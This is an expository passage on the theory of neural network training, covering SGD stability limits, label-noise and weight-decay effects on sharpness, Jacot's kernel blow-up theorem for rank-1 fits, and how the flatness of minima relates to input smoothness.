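Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of B examples, which makes sharp minima less stable. If the gradients of all the examples are perpendicular and Θ(x, x) is the same for each, an example's error changes only when the example is in the batch, and the step then multiplies the error by 1 − ηΘ(x, x)/B. SGD is therefore stable only if Θ(x, x) is at most 2B/η. With 1,000 examples, η = 0.01 and batches of 64, the limit is 12,800, compared with 200,000 for full-batch gradient descent.

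Wu, Wang and Su (2022) proved a more general bound in *The alignment property of SGD noise*. It limits the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues:

‖H‖_F ≤ (1/η) √(B/μ)

(The abstract gives the order of the bound as √(B/η), but the theorem and its proof give √B/η.) The number μ measures how strongly the batch noise concentrates in the sharp directions of the loss, relative to the size of the loss.

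The proof compares the expected loss before and after a step. Near an exact fit, the batch noise is proportional to the current loss. A step therefore multiplies the expected loss by at least η²μ‖H‖_F²/B. If this factor is above 1, a small disturbance raises the loss, the higher loss increases the noise, and the weights move away from the minimum exponentially fast.

At interpolation the Frobenius norm of the training kernel matrix is n times that of the Hessian, so the bound also restricts kernels whose size is spread over many moderate eigenvalues. In the example with perpendicular gradients, μ is almost exactly 1 and the bound allows Θ(x, x) up to about 25,300. That is twice the true limit, which is unsurprising because the proof uses only the noise and ignores the average step.

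The theorem assumes the squared loss, an exact fit and a network that is linear in its weights near the minimum. It also requires μ to stay above some positive number. Wu and colleagues proved that μ does so for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, and for certain models with fixed random features. For ordinary networks they relied on measurements. In a convolutional network, μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of weights grew more than a hundredfold.

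To test the escape, they ran full-batch gradient descent almost to convergence, then switched to small batches at the same learning rate. The minimum had been stable under gradient descent, but in their smaller models SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, several VGG networks ended close to the bound. However, SGD has a less clear-cut stability limit than gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness under SGD does not always level off and that no simple formula predicts where it will, although larger learning rates and smaller batches lower the sharpness.

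### Noise on the labels

Batch noise disappears at an exact fit, so SGD that starts at a bad interpolating solution stays there. In label-noise SGD, noise remains even at an exact fit because each step uses targets randomly shifted up or down by a fixed amount σ. Some practitioners add label noise when they train on large batches.

The two-weight network shows why this shrinks the kernel. If e is the error used in a step, the new weights are a − ηeb and b − ηea. Squaring and subtracting them gives

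a_new² − b_new² = (1 − η²e²)(a² − b²)

The weights a = 5 and b = 0.2 fit a target of 1 with a kernel of 25.04. Without noise, the error e is zero and the weights don't change. With noise σ = 1 and learning rate η = 0.01, the output fluctuates around 1 while the difference a² − b² slowly decays, halving in 6,000 to 7,000 steps. The weights drift along the curve of solutions towards a = b = 1, where the kernel is 2, the smallest value for any weights that fit the data. Halving the learning rate makes the drift about four times slower.

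Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) generalised this in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. They showed that label-noise SGD behaves as if the loss contained an extra penalty, with strength ησ²/B, on the eigenvalues λᵢ of the Hessian:

R = −(1/2η) Σᵢ log(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

For small learning rates, the penalty R is a quarter of the Hessian's trace, so at interpolation under the squared loss it penalises the trace of the kernel. An eigenvalue's contribution to R grows faster than the eigenvalue itself. With η = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 2 adds 0.5, about a quarter of its size, whereas an eigenvalue of 190 adds about 150, or about three quarters of its size. R becomes infinite when an eigenvalue reaches 2/η, the stability limit of gradient descent.

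The theorem assumes that:

- the network function and its first two derivatives change smoothly with the weights;
- the learning rate stays a fixed fraction below the stability limit;
- the loss is not too flat close to its minima;
- training starts near an exact fit.

Under these conditions, the weights at some time during training come close to a point where the penalised loss has almost no slope, but that point need not be the flattest solution.

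Li, Wang and Arora (2021) followed the drift over a longer period in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. As the learning rate η goes to zero, over about 1/η² steps, the weights move along the set of solutions in the direction that lowers the trace fastest. This result requires the solutions to form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank. That condition holds if the training kernel matrix has full rank at every exact fit. Gradient descent with tiny steps must also lead back to the surface from anywhere nearby.

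Li and colleagues proved that the lower trace improves generalisation in one model, where the task was to recover a linear rule that depends on only κ of d inputs. The number of examples needed was proportional to κ log d for label-noise SGD and to d for gradient descent with a fixed kernel. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) shows that, for the networks it covers and inputs of unit length, label-noise SGD with small enough steps comes arbitrarily close to the smallest trace of any zero-loss solution.

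These results suggest that SGD favours small kernels, but the main ones concern networks with a single output. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect can reverse in networks with several outputs, when some labels are noisier than others. The paper solves a deep linear network exactly, assuming that SGD with small steps picks the solution whose gradients fluctuate least. The fluctuation is the Hessian's trace with each output weighted in proportion to the noise on its labels. If the noise is equal on all outputs, SGD therefore picks the solution with the smallest trace. If it is unequal, SGD can reduce the fluctuation by making the noisy outputs less sensitive to the weights and the clean ones more sensitive, which raises the total trace.

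For a very deep network with two outputs, Xu and colleagues' formulas give a trace about three times its minimum when one output's noise is ten times the other's, and about 25 times its minimum when the ratio is a hundred. They also observed sharper solutions with unequal noise in non-linear networks, including transformers. In the linear network, sharpness stopped increasing when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent.

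The analysis covers only small learning rates and does not explain the edge of stability. Xu and colleagues note that very large learning rates might suppress the preference for sharpness. But the analysis does imply that, at small learning rates, a large kernel after SGD training can reflect how noise is distributed over the labels rather than a poor choice of function.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, which increases every eigenvalue of the Hessian by γ. The quadratic calculation then predicts that the sharpness of the original loss levels off at 2/η − γ, a negligible change from 2/η for typical values of γ. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, again with full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In a fully connected network with η = 0.02 and γ = 0.02, the sharpness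 settled at around 80 instead of the predicted 99.98. In convolutional networks, the sharpness still reached 2/η, with smaller oscillations.

Their explanation is that weight decay competes with progressive sharpening. Weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero, and if smaller weights mean lower sharpness, this pull can cancel the rise in sharpness before it reaches the limit. The pull became strong enough to do this in the fully connected network but not in the convolutional ones.

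The kernel's top eigenvalue followed the sharpness. Once the sharpness of the fully connected network had settled, stronger weight decay gave a lower eigenvalue and did not worsen test loss. Saether and colleagues used small networks and measured the kernel only in the fully connected one, but their results show that weight decay alone can give two networks trained at the same learning rate different kernels.

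The quadratic picture does not explain why the loss kept rising on some steps of the experiment. On a quadratic with curvature 80 and η = 0.02, the loss would fall at every step. Saether and colleagues conclude that a sharpness below the limit does not prove that training is stable.

### Optimisers that measure distance differently

An optimiser that multiplies the gradient by a matrix P before each step has a stability limit on the top eigenvalue of PH, called the adjusted sharpness, instead of on the top eigenvalue of H. For Adam, which rescales each weight separately, the adjusted sharpness levels off at the predicted limit. Čović and colleagues used Muon to train a network with five hidden layers on 1,600 images. With their momentum of 0.9, the predicted limit was 3.8/η, but the adjusted sharpness went well beyond that without destabilising training. They suspect that the steps point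 away from the sharpest directions of PH, but they do not establish Muon's true limit.

*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different measure of curvature. Ordinary sharpness is the largest curvature over all weight changes of length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. The paper replaces this length with whichever norm the optimiser uses to limit its steps. For spectral gradient descent, on which Muon builds, the norm of a change to a weight matrix is the largest factor by which that change can stretch a vector. Measured this way, the curvature again rose to 2/η and hovered at or slightly above that value.

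The two findings are compatible because the top eigenvalue of PH and the curvature in Muon's own norm are different quantities. Islamov and colleagues had no exact method for computing their measure in most norms, so many of their values are estimates that may be too low. In one of their experiments, which used an optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount, ordinary sharpness stayed far below 2/η even though training was at its edge of stability.

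A minimum may have more than one stability limit. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) proves that when gradient descent uses a non-Euclidean geometry, the limit can depend on the direction from which the weights approach. At the same learning rate, a minimum can then attract the weights from some starting points and repel them from others.

The cap of 2n/η on the kernel's top eigenvalue therefore applies only to plain full-batch gradient descent with the squared loss. That eigenvalue describes the response to weight changes of Euclidean length 1, and an optimiser with a different norm limits the response to a different set of changes. A kernel that training cannot produce with one combination of optimiser, learning rate and loss can be ordinary with another.

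## Functions that squeeze the data through too few dimensions

A deep network can fit its training data by compressing every input to a single number and then computing the right answer from that number. Jacot's 2023 theorem on kernel blow-up concerns these fits, and it is the most explicit version of the argument that a large kernel means a narrow minimum. It precisely defines a kind of bad function and proves an inequality about it, so readers can check how much of the conclusion the proof supports.

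### Counting the dimensions that a function needs

Suppose a function f takes 20 numbers and returns 20 others, but the outputs depend only on two quantities computed from the inputs. Then f splits into two stages, f = h∘g, where g reduces the input to two numbers and h turns these into the output. The bottleneck rank of f is the smallest number of intermediate values for which such a split exists with both stages piecewise linear. (ReLU networks compute exactly the functions made of finitely many linear pieces.) For a linear function, the bottleneck rank equals the ordinary rank of its matrix.

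The Jacobian rank is the highest rank that the input Jacobian reaches at any point. It counts the directions in which the output can move locally, and it never exceeds the bottleneck rank. The two ranks differ for the identity function on a circle. Its output can move only along the circle, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But no continuous function can map a circle into a line in a way that another continuous function can undo, so the bottleneck rank is 2.

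*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) showed why weight decay in deep networks favours functions of low rank. The representation cost R(f; L) is the smallest squared norm ‖θ‖² of any weights with which a network of L layers computes f (L now stands for depth, not the loss). Training with weight decay balances the quality of the fit against this cost. A very deep network can compute a function of rank k by using a few layers for g, a few for h, and the rest to pass k numbers along unchanged. Each of these middle layers needs k weights equal to 1, which adds k to the squared norm, so the total is about kL.

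Jacot proved that R(f; L)/L tends to a value between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank as the depth L grows, and conjectured that the limit is always the bottleneck rank. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) gives similar upper and lower bounds for residual networks.

The 2023 paper adds the next terms of the expansion:

R(f; L) = L·R⁽⁰⁾(f) + R⁽¹⁾(f) + R⁽²⁾(f)/L + …

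Here R⁽⁰⁾ is the rank term, and R⁽¹⁾ measures how irregular the function is. R⁽¹⁾ is at least 2 log |Jf(x)|₊ at every x where the input Jacobian Jf(x) has rank R⁽⁰⁾. |Jf(x)|₊ is the product of the Jacobian's non-zero singular values, which are the factors by which the function stretches small steps.

A chain of L weights multiplied together shows where the first two terms come from. If the product is s, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when all the weights are equal, and it is then

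L·s^(2/L) = L + 2 log s + 2(log s)²/L + …

The rank is 1, and for large L the slope s matters mainly through its logarithm. With 50 layers and a slope of 100, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 60.1, and the first two terms give 59.2. Passing two numbers through unchanged requires a sum of 100. At this depth, using one dimension requires a smaller sum than using two unless its slope exceeds 2²⁵, about 34 million. Weight decay in a deep network therefore favours functions that use few dimensions, even if they are very steep.

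Jacot saw this preference when training networks on a synthetic task. The outputs depended on two of the eight hidden variables that generated the inputs, so the true rank was 2. Deeper networks ended with fewer dimensions in their middle layers. Among networks with the same rank, each added layer increased the squared norm of the weights by roughly that rank. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights went to zero.

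### A curve through every output

A linear network cannot fit the data if its rank is too low, but a non-linear network can fit any finite dataset with a function of rank 1. The first stage, g, projects the inputs onto a line, where each lands at a different point. The second stage, h, follows a curve that passes through the right output at each of these n points.

If the correct outputs come from a function of rank k\* and fill a k\*-dimensional region, the curve has to pass through n points scattered across that region. Neighbouring points are about n^(−1/k\*) apart, so the curve's length is at least of order n^(1 − 1/k\*). For 10,000 points in a square of side 1, neighbours are about 0.01 apart and the curve is roughly 100 long.

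The function also has to be steep. Suppose the input moves in a straight line between the two training inputs whose outputs come first and last on the curve, and the line stays inside the input domain. The intermediate number g(x) changes continuously, so it passes through every value between those at the two ends, and the output travels the whole curve, a distance of about 100. If the two inputs are at most 1 apart, the slope must reach about 100 somewhere on the line, even if the true function has a slope of 1 everywhere.

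Such a function does badly on new data. When the inputs have two or more dimensions, g sends whole curves of inputs to the same number, so f gives them all the same output even where the correct outputs differ. A new input falls between two training inputs on the line, but they may have nothing else in common with it.

Using too many dimensions does less harm, because a function of higher rank can approximate the true one arbitrarily closely. Jacot often saw training end with too many dimensions and was unsure how to prevent it. The absence of fits with too few dimensions is surprising, because Jacot had proved in 2022 that a function of approximately rank 1 minimises the regularised loss in a deep enough network. Jacot and Kaiser also recovered the true rank in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024), where they trained a variant of residual networks on a function that passed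 20 inputs through five dimensions, and the networks used five.

*Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) proved that, in linear networks, SGD can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but not back. These jumps are harmless in a linear network as long as ranks that are too low cannot fit the data. Non-linear networks can fit the data even when the rank is too low, so if SGD behaves similarly in them, something else must keep training away from rank 1.

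### The explanation by weight norm

Large weights are one possible reason. The bound on R⁽¹⁾ implies that a rank-1 fit with slope n^(1 − 1/k\*) has a squared norm of at least about L + 2(1 − 1/k\*) log n. The true function needs a squared norm of about k\*L plus a constant independent of n, so with enough data the steep fit needs a larger norm than the true function.

How much data this takes depends strongly on the depth. For k\* = 2, the condition in the 2022 paper becomes n > 2^L, ignoring its unknown constants. Ten thousand examples are enough for 13 layers, while 25 layers need about 34 million. If the network is too deep for the condition to hold, the bound no longer shows that the true function has a smaller norm than the rank-1 fit, and in very deep networks the rank-1 fit has the smaller norm. The explanation also assumes that gradient descent finds the solution with the smaller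 norm. Jacot proposed narrowness as a second explanation that does not need this assumption.

### The kernel, layer by layer

The trace of the kernel at a single input is a sum over the layers of the network:

Tr Θ(x, x) = Σ_ℓ ‖α_(ℓ−1)(x)‖² · ‖J_ℓ(x)‖²

The vector α_(ℓ−1)(x) contains the activations that enter layer ℓ. J_ℓ(x) is the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to the sums that layer ℓ computes before its activation function, so it measures how steep the rest of the network is. (With several outputs, the trace adds up the diagonal of Θ(x, x). The norm of J_ℓ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

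The formula follows from the chain rule. If a weight connects unit j to unit i, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight is the activation of unit j times the sensitivity of the output to unit i. Summing the squares of these products over a layer gives the squared size of the activations times the squared size of the sensitivities. The formula leaves out the small contribution from biases.

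In the chain of L equal weights with input 1 and slope s, each layer contributes s^(2 − 2/L), so the kernel is L·s^(2 − 2/L). The factor L arises because a change in the weights can be spread over all the layers. For a slope of 1, if each weight changes by 1/√L, the whole change has length 1, but the effects on the output add up to √L. The kernel is the square of this response, which is L.

This is why Jacot takes the kernel's normal size to be of order L, which allows for a constant factor that depends on the function. With 50 layers and a slope of 100, the chain's kernel is about 416,000, or 8,300 times L, but a line of slope 100 requires a kernel that large. The blow-up Jacot looks for is growth in this factor as n increases while the true function stays the same.

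A learning rate of order 1/L keeps the kernel at its normal size. With η = 2/(cL), the stability limit keeps the top eigenvalue of Θ(X, X), divided by n, at or below cL at an exact fit under the squared loss. Wen and Jacot (2024), in *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?*, use the same reasoning for convolutional networks and expose a weakness in it. Because the trace can be much larger than the top eigenvalue, this bound on the top eigenvalue limits the average trace to order L only up to a factor that may grow with n. The 2023 paper omits this factor, even though the kernel is supposed to blow up as n grows.

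Jacot also used the cap to show that if a network's squared norm is at most kL plus a constant, and the function it computes has a Jacobian of rank k at some input, then most of its weight matrices have k singular values close to 1 and all others close to 0. The hidden activations need not be nearly k-dimensional as well, because very large activations can make up for small singular values. Jacot found a simple function for which activations can grow without limit as layers are added.

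This function leaves three numbers x, y and z unchanged if x is at most y, and otherwise adds a multiple of x − y to z. A deep network can compute it with small weights by enlarging x and y a little in each layer while shrinking z, making the addition in the middle, and then undoing the scaling. Enlarging two coordinates by 1% and shrinking the third by 2% raises a layer's squared norm only from 3 to about 3.001, and the weight needed for the addition falls exponentially with the number of layers. If the kernel's trace is at most cL, the activations cannot grow like this in most layers, because each term of the trace multiplies the activations by the steepness of the remaining layers, which cannot become too small.

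### Steepness over a short distance

Jacot's Proposition 9 is a first attempt to show that a steep function has a large kernel. It starts from the way the kernel Θ(x, y) changes as both of its inputs move. The rate of this change at x = y is at least L·‖Jf(x)‖^(2 − 2/L), so the kernel of a steep function varies rapidly from place to place. (The printed statement has an additional factor of 2, which the proof does not support and the chain of equal weights contradicts.)

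To get from the rate of change to the size of the kernel, take a straight segment between two inputs on which no unit switches on or off. The network is linear there, so the activations change linearly along the segment while the steepness of the remaining layers stays fixed. By the layer formula, the kernel is then a quadratic function of position. If d is the length of the segment and s the slope of the function along it, the second derivative of this parabola, with position running from 0 to 1, is at least 2L·d²·s^(2 − 2/L). A parabola that never goes below zero must reach at least an eighth of its second derivative at one of its ends. At one of the two inputs, the kernel is therefore at least

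(L/4)·d²·s^(2 − 2/L)

For large L the exponent is close to 2, and s·d is the distance the output moves between the two inputs, so the bound becomes L/4 times the square of that distance. A slope of 1,000 over a distance of 0.001 gives the same bound as a slope of 1 over a distance of 1.

This bound is too weak for the curve through 10,000 points. Between two successive outputs, the input moves by about 0.0001 and the output by about 0.01. Even if no unit switches on or off between them, the bound is only about L/40,000, far below the kernel's normal size. The kernel can in principle stay this small despite the steep slope, because the activations might be close to zero on the segment. A proof that the kernel blows up has to rule that out, which requires considering more than one short segment at a time.

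### The blow-up theorem

Jacot's Theorem 10 uses all n outputs at once. Suppose a network fits the training data exactly with a function of bottleneck rank 1, although the data come from a function whose Jacobian has rank k\* > 1 somewhere. Write the squared norm of its weights as L + c₁. If the network is deep enough, then with high probability over the choice of training inputs there is an input x at which

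Tr Θ(x, x) ≥ c″ · L · e^(−c₁) · n^(4 − 4/k\*)

where c″ is a constant. The proof has four steps.

1. Because the squared norm exceeds L by only c₁, many of the weight matrices are almost of rank 1. Each of these layers passes on little more than a single number, so its inputs are effectively positions on a line.
2. The outputs are about n^(−1/k\*) apart, and the rest of the network has to tell them apart by these positions alone. If the later layers stretch distances by at most a factor B, neighbouring positions must be at least n^(−1/k\*)/B apart. The n positions then span a length of at least n^(1 − 1/k\*)/B, and at least half of them lie at a distance of that order from zero. These are the large activations.
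3. On most stretches between successive outputs, the whole function reaches a slope of order n^(1 − 1/k\*). If the earlier layers stretch distances by at most a factor A, the later layers must have a slope of at least n^(1 − 1/k\*)/A there.
4. Each such layer contributes the product of the squared activations and the squared slope to the kernel, which is at least of order n^(4 − 4/k\*)/(AB)². The weight norm limits AB to e^(c₁/2), and the number of such layers is proportional to L.

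In the example with k\* = 2 and 10,000 outputs, c₁ must be at least about log n, and at this minimum AB is at most 100. If all the stretching happens in the later layers, the positions on the hidden line span a length of about 1 and the later layers have a slope of 100. If it all happens in the earlier layers, the positions span a length of 100 and the later layers have a slope of 1. Either way, each layer contributes about 10,000 to the kernel.

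Such a fit would be fragile. Suppose the hidden line is 100 long, with examples spaced 0.01 apart. Raising the weight that carries each example's position from 1 to 1.01 stretches the line by 1%. The example at the far end moves by 1, about a hundred times the spacing, so the network returns the output for a quite different example.

The strength of the theorem depends on c₁. For k\* = 2 and n = 10,000, leaving out the constant c″:

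| c₁ | Kernel relative to L | e^(c₁)·n^(2/k\*) |
|---|---|---|
| log n ≈ 9.2 | 10,000 | 10⁸ |
| 1.5 log n ≈ 13.8 | 100 | 10¹⁰ |
| 2 log n ≈ 18.4 | 1 | 10¹² |

The last column gives the main factor in the depth that the proof requires. At c₁ = 2 log n, the bound falls to the kernel's normal size and no longer implies a blow-up. The theorem therefore applies only to rank-1 fits whose weights are close to the smallest possible. A fit whose squared norm exceeds the minimum by about 9 may or may not have a huge kernel.

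### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not prove that the minimum is sharp. Its input x can lie anywhere in the input domain, and a kernel that is large only at points between the training inputs does not make the loss sharp.

Even one training input with such a kernel might not make the trace of the Hessian unusually large. For k\* = 2 and the smallest possible c₁, the kernel at x is of order nL. The trace is an average over n examples, so a single such input adds only order L to it, which is the normal amount. The proof does produce many such points, since its estimates imply that at least a twelfth of the stretches between successive outputs contain one. But these stretches all lie on one straight line through the input domain, and in two or more dimensions this line will usually miss every training input except the two at its ends.

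Part of this gap looks easy to close. The large activations follow from the spacing of the outputs, so the same reasoning should apply to the training inputs. It is harder to show that the function is steep at those inputs, because it only has to be steep somewhere between one output and the next. A fit could level off around every training output and rise only in between. If it levelled off over half of each stretch, it would have to be twice as steep on the other half, which would raise the lower bound on c₁ by only 2 log 2, or about 1.4. The additional bends might add more. If the last few layers did the levelling, the earlier layers would contribute nothing to the kernel at the training inputs.

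A minimum of this kind would still be narrow in the everyday sense, because stretching a hidden line of length 100 by 0.01% is enough to give positions at the far end their neighbours' outputs. But the Hessian would not show this, as it does not for confident classifiers, and gradient descent that started close enough to the minimum could stay there.

If the kernel were large at the training inputs, the missing factor of n in the cap would probably not matter. In a layer that passes on a single number, only changing the strength of that one connection has a sizeable first-order effect. The gradients of all the training outputs are therefore nearly parallel, so the top eigenvalue is almost equal to the trace. Plain gradient descent would then be about as sensitive to the blow-up as the trace is.

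The depth condition is a more serious limitation in practice. The weight matrices in the middle layers are only approximately of rank 1, and their remaining singular values are of order 1/√L. The proof requires these to be too small to help separate outputs that are n^(−1/k\*) apart. According to the paper's appendix, this holds if

L ≥ (4/c²) · e^(c₁+1) · n^(2/k\*) · D² · (c₁ − 2 log |Jf(x)|₊)/p

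where D is the diameter of the input domain, c relates the spacing of the outputs to n^(−1/k\*), and p is the share of layers that the proof uses. With k\* = 2 and 10,000 examples, the factor e^(c₁)·n^(2/k\*) alone is a hundred million or more. Most of the other factors increase the requirement further. The last one can reduce it, because the difference in brackets shrinks as c₁ approaches its lower bound.

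Jacot presented the narrowness argument as an improvement on the weight-norm argument because it holds at any large enough depth. For this dataset, however, the weight-norm argument applies up to about 13 layers, and the narrowness theorem applies only from roughly a hundred million layers. Most deep networks that people train fall between the two ranges. The required depth comes from one method of proof, and the blow-up may well begin at a much smaller depth.

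The theorem also assumes that the function has bottleneck rank exactly 1, which a trained network would only approximate. Jacot left open why training avoids ranks between 1 and k\*. The proof orders the outputs along a line, and points on a surface have no such order.

No experiment has tested the inequality at a minimum that training reached, because training never produced a rank-1 fit where Jacot could measure the kernel. One could build such a fit by hand from a projection and a piecewise linear curve, then measure the kernel at the training inputs, but the 2023 paper doesn't report doing this.

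### Later work with the same tools

Later papers by Jacot and co-authors reuse the order-L kernel but do not extend the blow-up theorem. Wen and Jacot assume that a learning rate of order 1/L keeps the trace below cL, and conclude from this that the activations of convolutional networks stay bounded in most layers.

A more complete result concerns networks that end in several linear layers. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, studied classifiers with L₁ non-linear layers followed by L₂ linear ones. Neural collapse is the tendency of a trained classifier to map all training examples of a class to nearly the same point in its last hidden layer, with the points for different classes arranged symmetrically. For any such network that fits the labels, they proved that the top eigenvalue of the training kernel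 matrix is at least

(s − ε)² · L₂ / (K²r²)

where K is the number of classes, r is a bound on the largest singular value of any weight matrix, ε is the fitting error, and s is the smallest singular value of the matrix of labels. If each class has n/K examples, s² equals n/K. At an exact fit, the top eigenvalue divided by n is then at least L₂/(K³r²). This turns the claim that no useful network has a kernel much smaller than its depth into an inequality, at least for the linear layers.

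Jacot and colleagues also used the kernel to limit how badly conditioned the linear layers can be. The condition number of a linear map is the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which it stretches its inputs. They showed that the kernel's top eigenvalue is at least a constant times the sum, over the linear layers, of the squared condition number of the map from that layer onwards. If many of these maps were badly conditioned, the eigenvalue would be far larger than L₂. A learning rate of η₀/L₂ caps it at about 2L₂/η₀, so the map from at least one layer in the first half of the linear part onwards must be well conditioned.

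This argument avoids the main gap in the blow-up theorem because it concerns the kernel at the training inputs and the eigenvalue that gradient descent limits. It assumes that training ends at or below the edge of stability, which experiments support but no theorem guarantees for networks of this kind. It does not cover a badly conditioned linear part, which distorts the arrangement of the classes without squeezing them through too few dimensions.

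Training may also avoid rank-1 fits for a reason unrelated to narrow minima. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) analysed networks that start with very small weights, and therefore near a saddle, a point where the loss has zero slope but decreases in some directions. They proved that in the direction of fastest escape, the deeper layers are approximately rank 1. At layer ℓ, the second singular value is smaller than the first by a factor that grows like ℓ^(1/4).

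Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then moves from one saddle to the next, and that the bottleneck rank rises until the network can fit the data. Training would then approach the true rank from below and stop there. But a ReLU network can always fit the data with rank 1, so the conjecture holds only if training adds a dimension before it finds a curve through all the outputs. The proof covers only the escape from the first saddle and does not show why the rank should rise after that.

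## From flat minima to smooth functions

The usual argument for flat minima concerns the weights. Huang and Deng say that at flatter minima the learned function depends less on the exact values of the weights, which makes it simpler in effect. But after training, the weights stay fixed and the inputs change. A flat minimum should therefore help on new data if a function that changes little under small changes to the weights also changes little under small changes to the inputs. This holds to some extent, because a network multiplies its inputs by weights before doing anything else with them.

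### Trading a change of input for a change of weights

Ma and Ying (2021) based their argument in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* on this multiplication. The rest of the network receives the input x only through the product W₁x, where W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights. Moving the input from x to x + Δ changes this product by W₁Δ. Keeping the input at x and adding W₁Δxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁ changes it by the same amount. The length of this weight change is at most ‖W₁‖·‖Δ‖/‖x‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If ‖W₁‖ = 2 and the input has length 10, moving the input by 0.5 has the same effect as a weight change of length at most 0.1. If no weight change that small moves the output much, the change of input doesn't move it much either.

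For very small changes, the chain rule gives the exact relation. If s is the gradient of the output with respect to W₁x, then

∇_W₁ f = s xᵀ and ∇_x f = W₁ᵀs

The gradient on the left has length ‖s‖·‖x‖, and the one on the right has length at most ‖W₁‖·‖s‖. Eliminating ‖s‖ gives

‖∇_x f(x)‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f(x)‖

The left-hand side is the slope of the learned function at x, which is the size of its input Jacobian. On the right, the squared gradient for the first layer is one part of the kernel Θ(x, x), so it cannot exceed the whole. At interpolation under the squared loss, the average of Θ(xᵢ, xᵢ) over the training inputs is the trace of the Hessian H. Squaring and averaging therefore gives

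(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇_x f(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) · Tr H

The function cannot be steep at a typical training input if the trace is small, the first-layer weights are moderate and no input is tiny.

Ma and Ying also compared the two gradients in a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST and a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10, using SGD with a range of learning rates and batch sizes. For each solution they plotted the root-mean-square gradient with respect to the weights against the same quantity for the inputs. The two correlated strongly, and both were smaller after training with large learning rates or small batches. The mean squared weight gradient is the trace of the training kernel matrix divided by n, so in these runs networks with a larger kernel trace tended to be steeper in their inputs. The plots do not show test error.

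The factor ‖W₁‖² could make the inequality useless. In a ReLU network, one can enlarge the first layer and shrink the second without changing the function, making the bound arbitrarily loose. Ma and Ying reply that gradient descent keeps neighbouring layers roughly in balance. In the FashionMNIST network, the average ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps and had almost stopped growing by then. This growth loosened the bound on the mean squared slope by a factor of about five. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) instead reformulates the argument on a loss surface with these rescalings removed.

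### From slope to test error

A moderate slope at the training inputs limits the error on a new input only if the new input is close to one of them. Ma and Ying therefore assume that all but a fraction ε of new inputs lie within a distance δ of some training input. They also assume an exact fit, and that the weight gradients do not grow too much when the weights move a little. If M bounds the size of both the learned function and the target, then up to constants the expected squared error is at most

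n^(1/k) δ² + εM²

The number k is the order of stability. A minimum is k-th order stable for SGD if the k-th moments of the weights' deviation from it do not grow under a quadratic approximation of the loss. Stability at k = 1 constrains only the average deviation, while stability at larger k also rules out rare, large deviations. The constant in the bound contains the number of weights raised to the power 1/k, which for ten million weights is ten million at k = 1 but about 5 at k = 10.

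On data with d intrinsic dimensions, δ shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so the first term goes to zero if d is less than 2k, though the paper gives the stricter condition that d is less than k. With d = k = 10, a hundred times more data reduces that term by only 37%. The bound supports the idea that flat minima generalise on low-dimensional data, but it is far too loose to predict a particular network's test error.

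### Why the inequality does not work in reverse

Solving the slope inequality for the kernel gives

Θ(x, x) ≥ ‖x‖² · ‖∇_x f(x)‖² / ‖W₁‖²

If a function is steep at a training input, then either the kernel there or the first-layer weights must therefore be large. For a slope of 100 at an input of length 1, with ‖W₁‖ = 2, the kernel is at least 2,500. This gives a version of the argument's first claim without the conditions on rank and depth in Jacot's theorem.

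Predicting poor generalisation from a large kernel requires the converse, that a large kernel implies a steep function. The inequality does not imply this, and a linear model f(x) = wx shows that it is false. If the inputs are lengths of around 1 metre and w = 1, the kernel x² is about 1. Recording the same lengths in centimetres makes the inputs 100 times larger, so w = 0.01 gives the same predictions. The slope falls to 0.01, but the kernel rises to about 10,000. The kernel has the same value when w = 0 and the output is zero everywhere.

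Large activations have the same effect inside a network. A hidden unit that equals 100 on every input, with an outgoing weight of 0.01, adds a constant 1 to the output and leaves the slope unchanged, but its outgoing weight adds 10,000 to the kernel. The loss in these examples is sharp, and training would need a small learning rate, but the sharpness is unrelated to the quality of the function.

MacDonald and colleagues observed this effect in small fully connected networks, which they trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images after multiplying the pixel values by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Scaling the inputs down moves the images closer together, so the function has to be steeper to separate them. The input Jacobian did grow more with the smaller inputs, but the sharpness grew less, because the activations were also smaller. Ranking these networks by sharpness would have put them in the wrong order of steepness.

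### What can separate slope from sharpness

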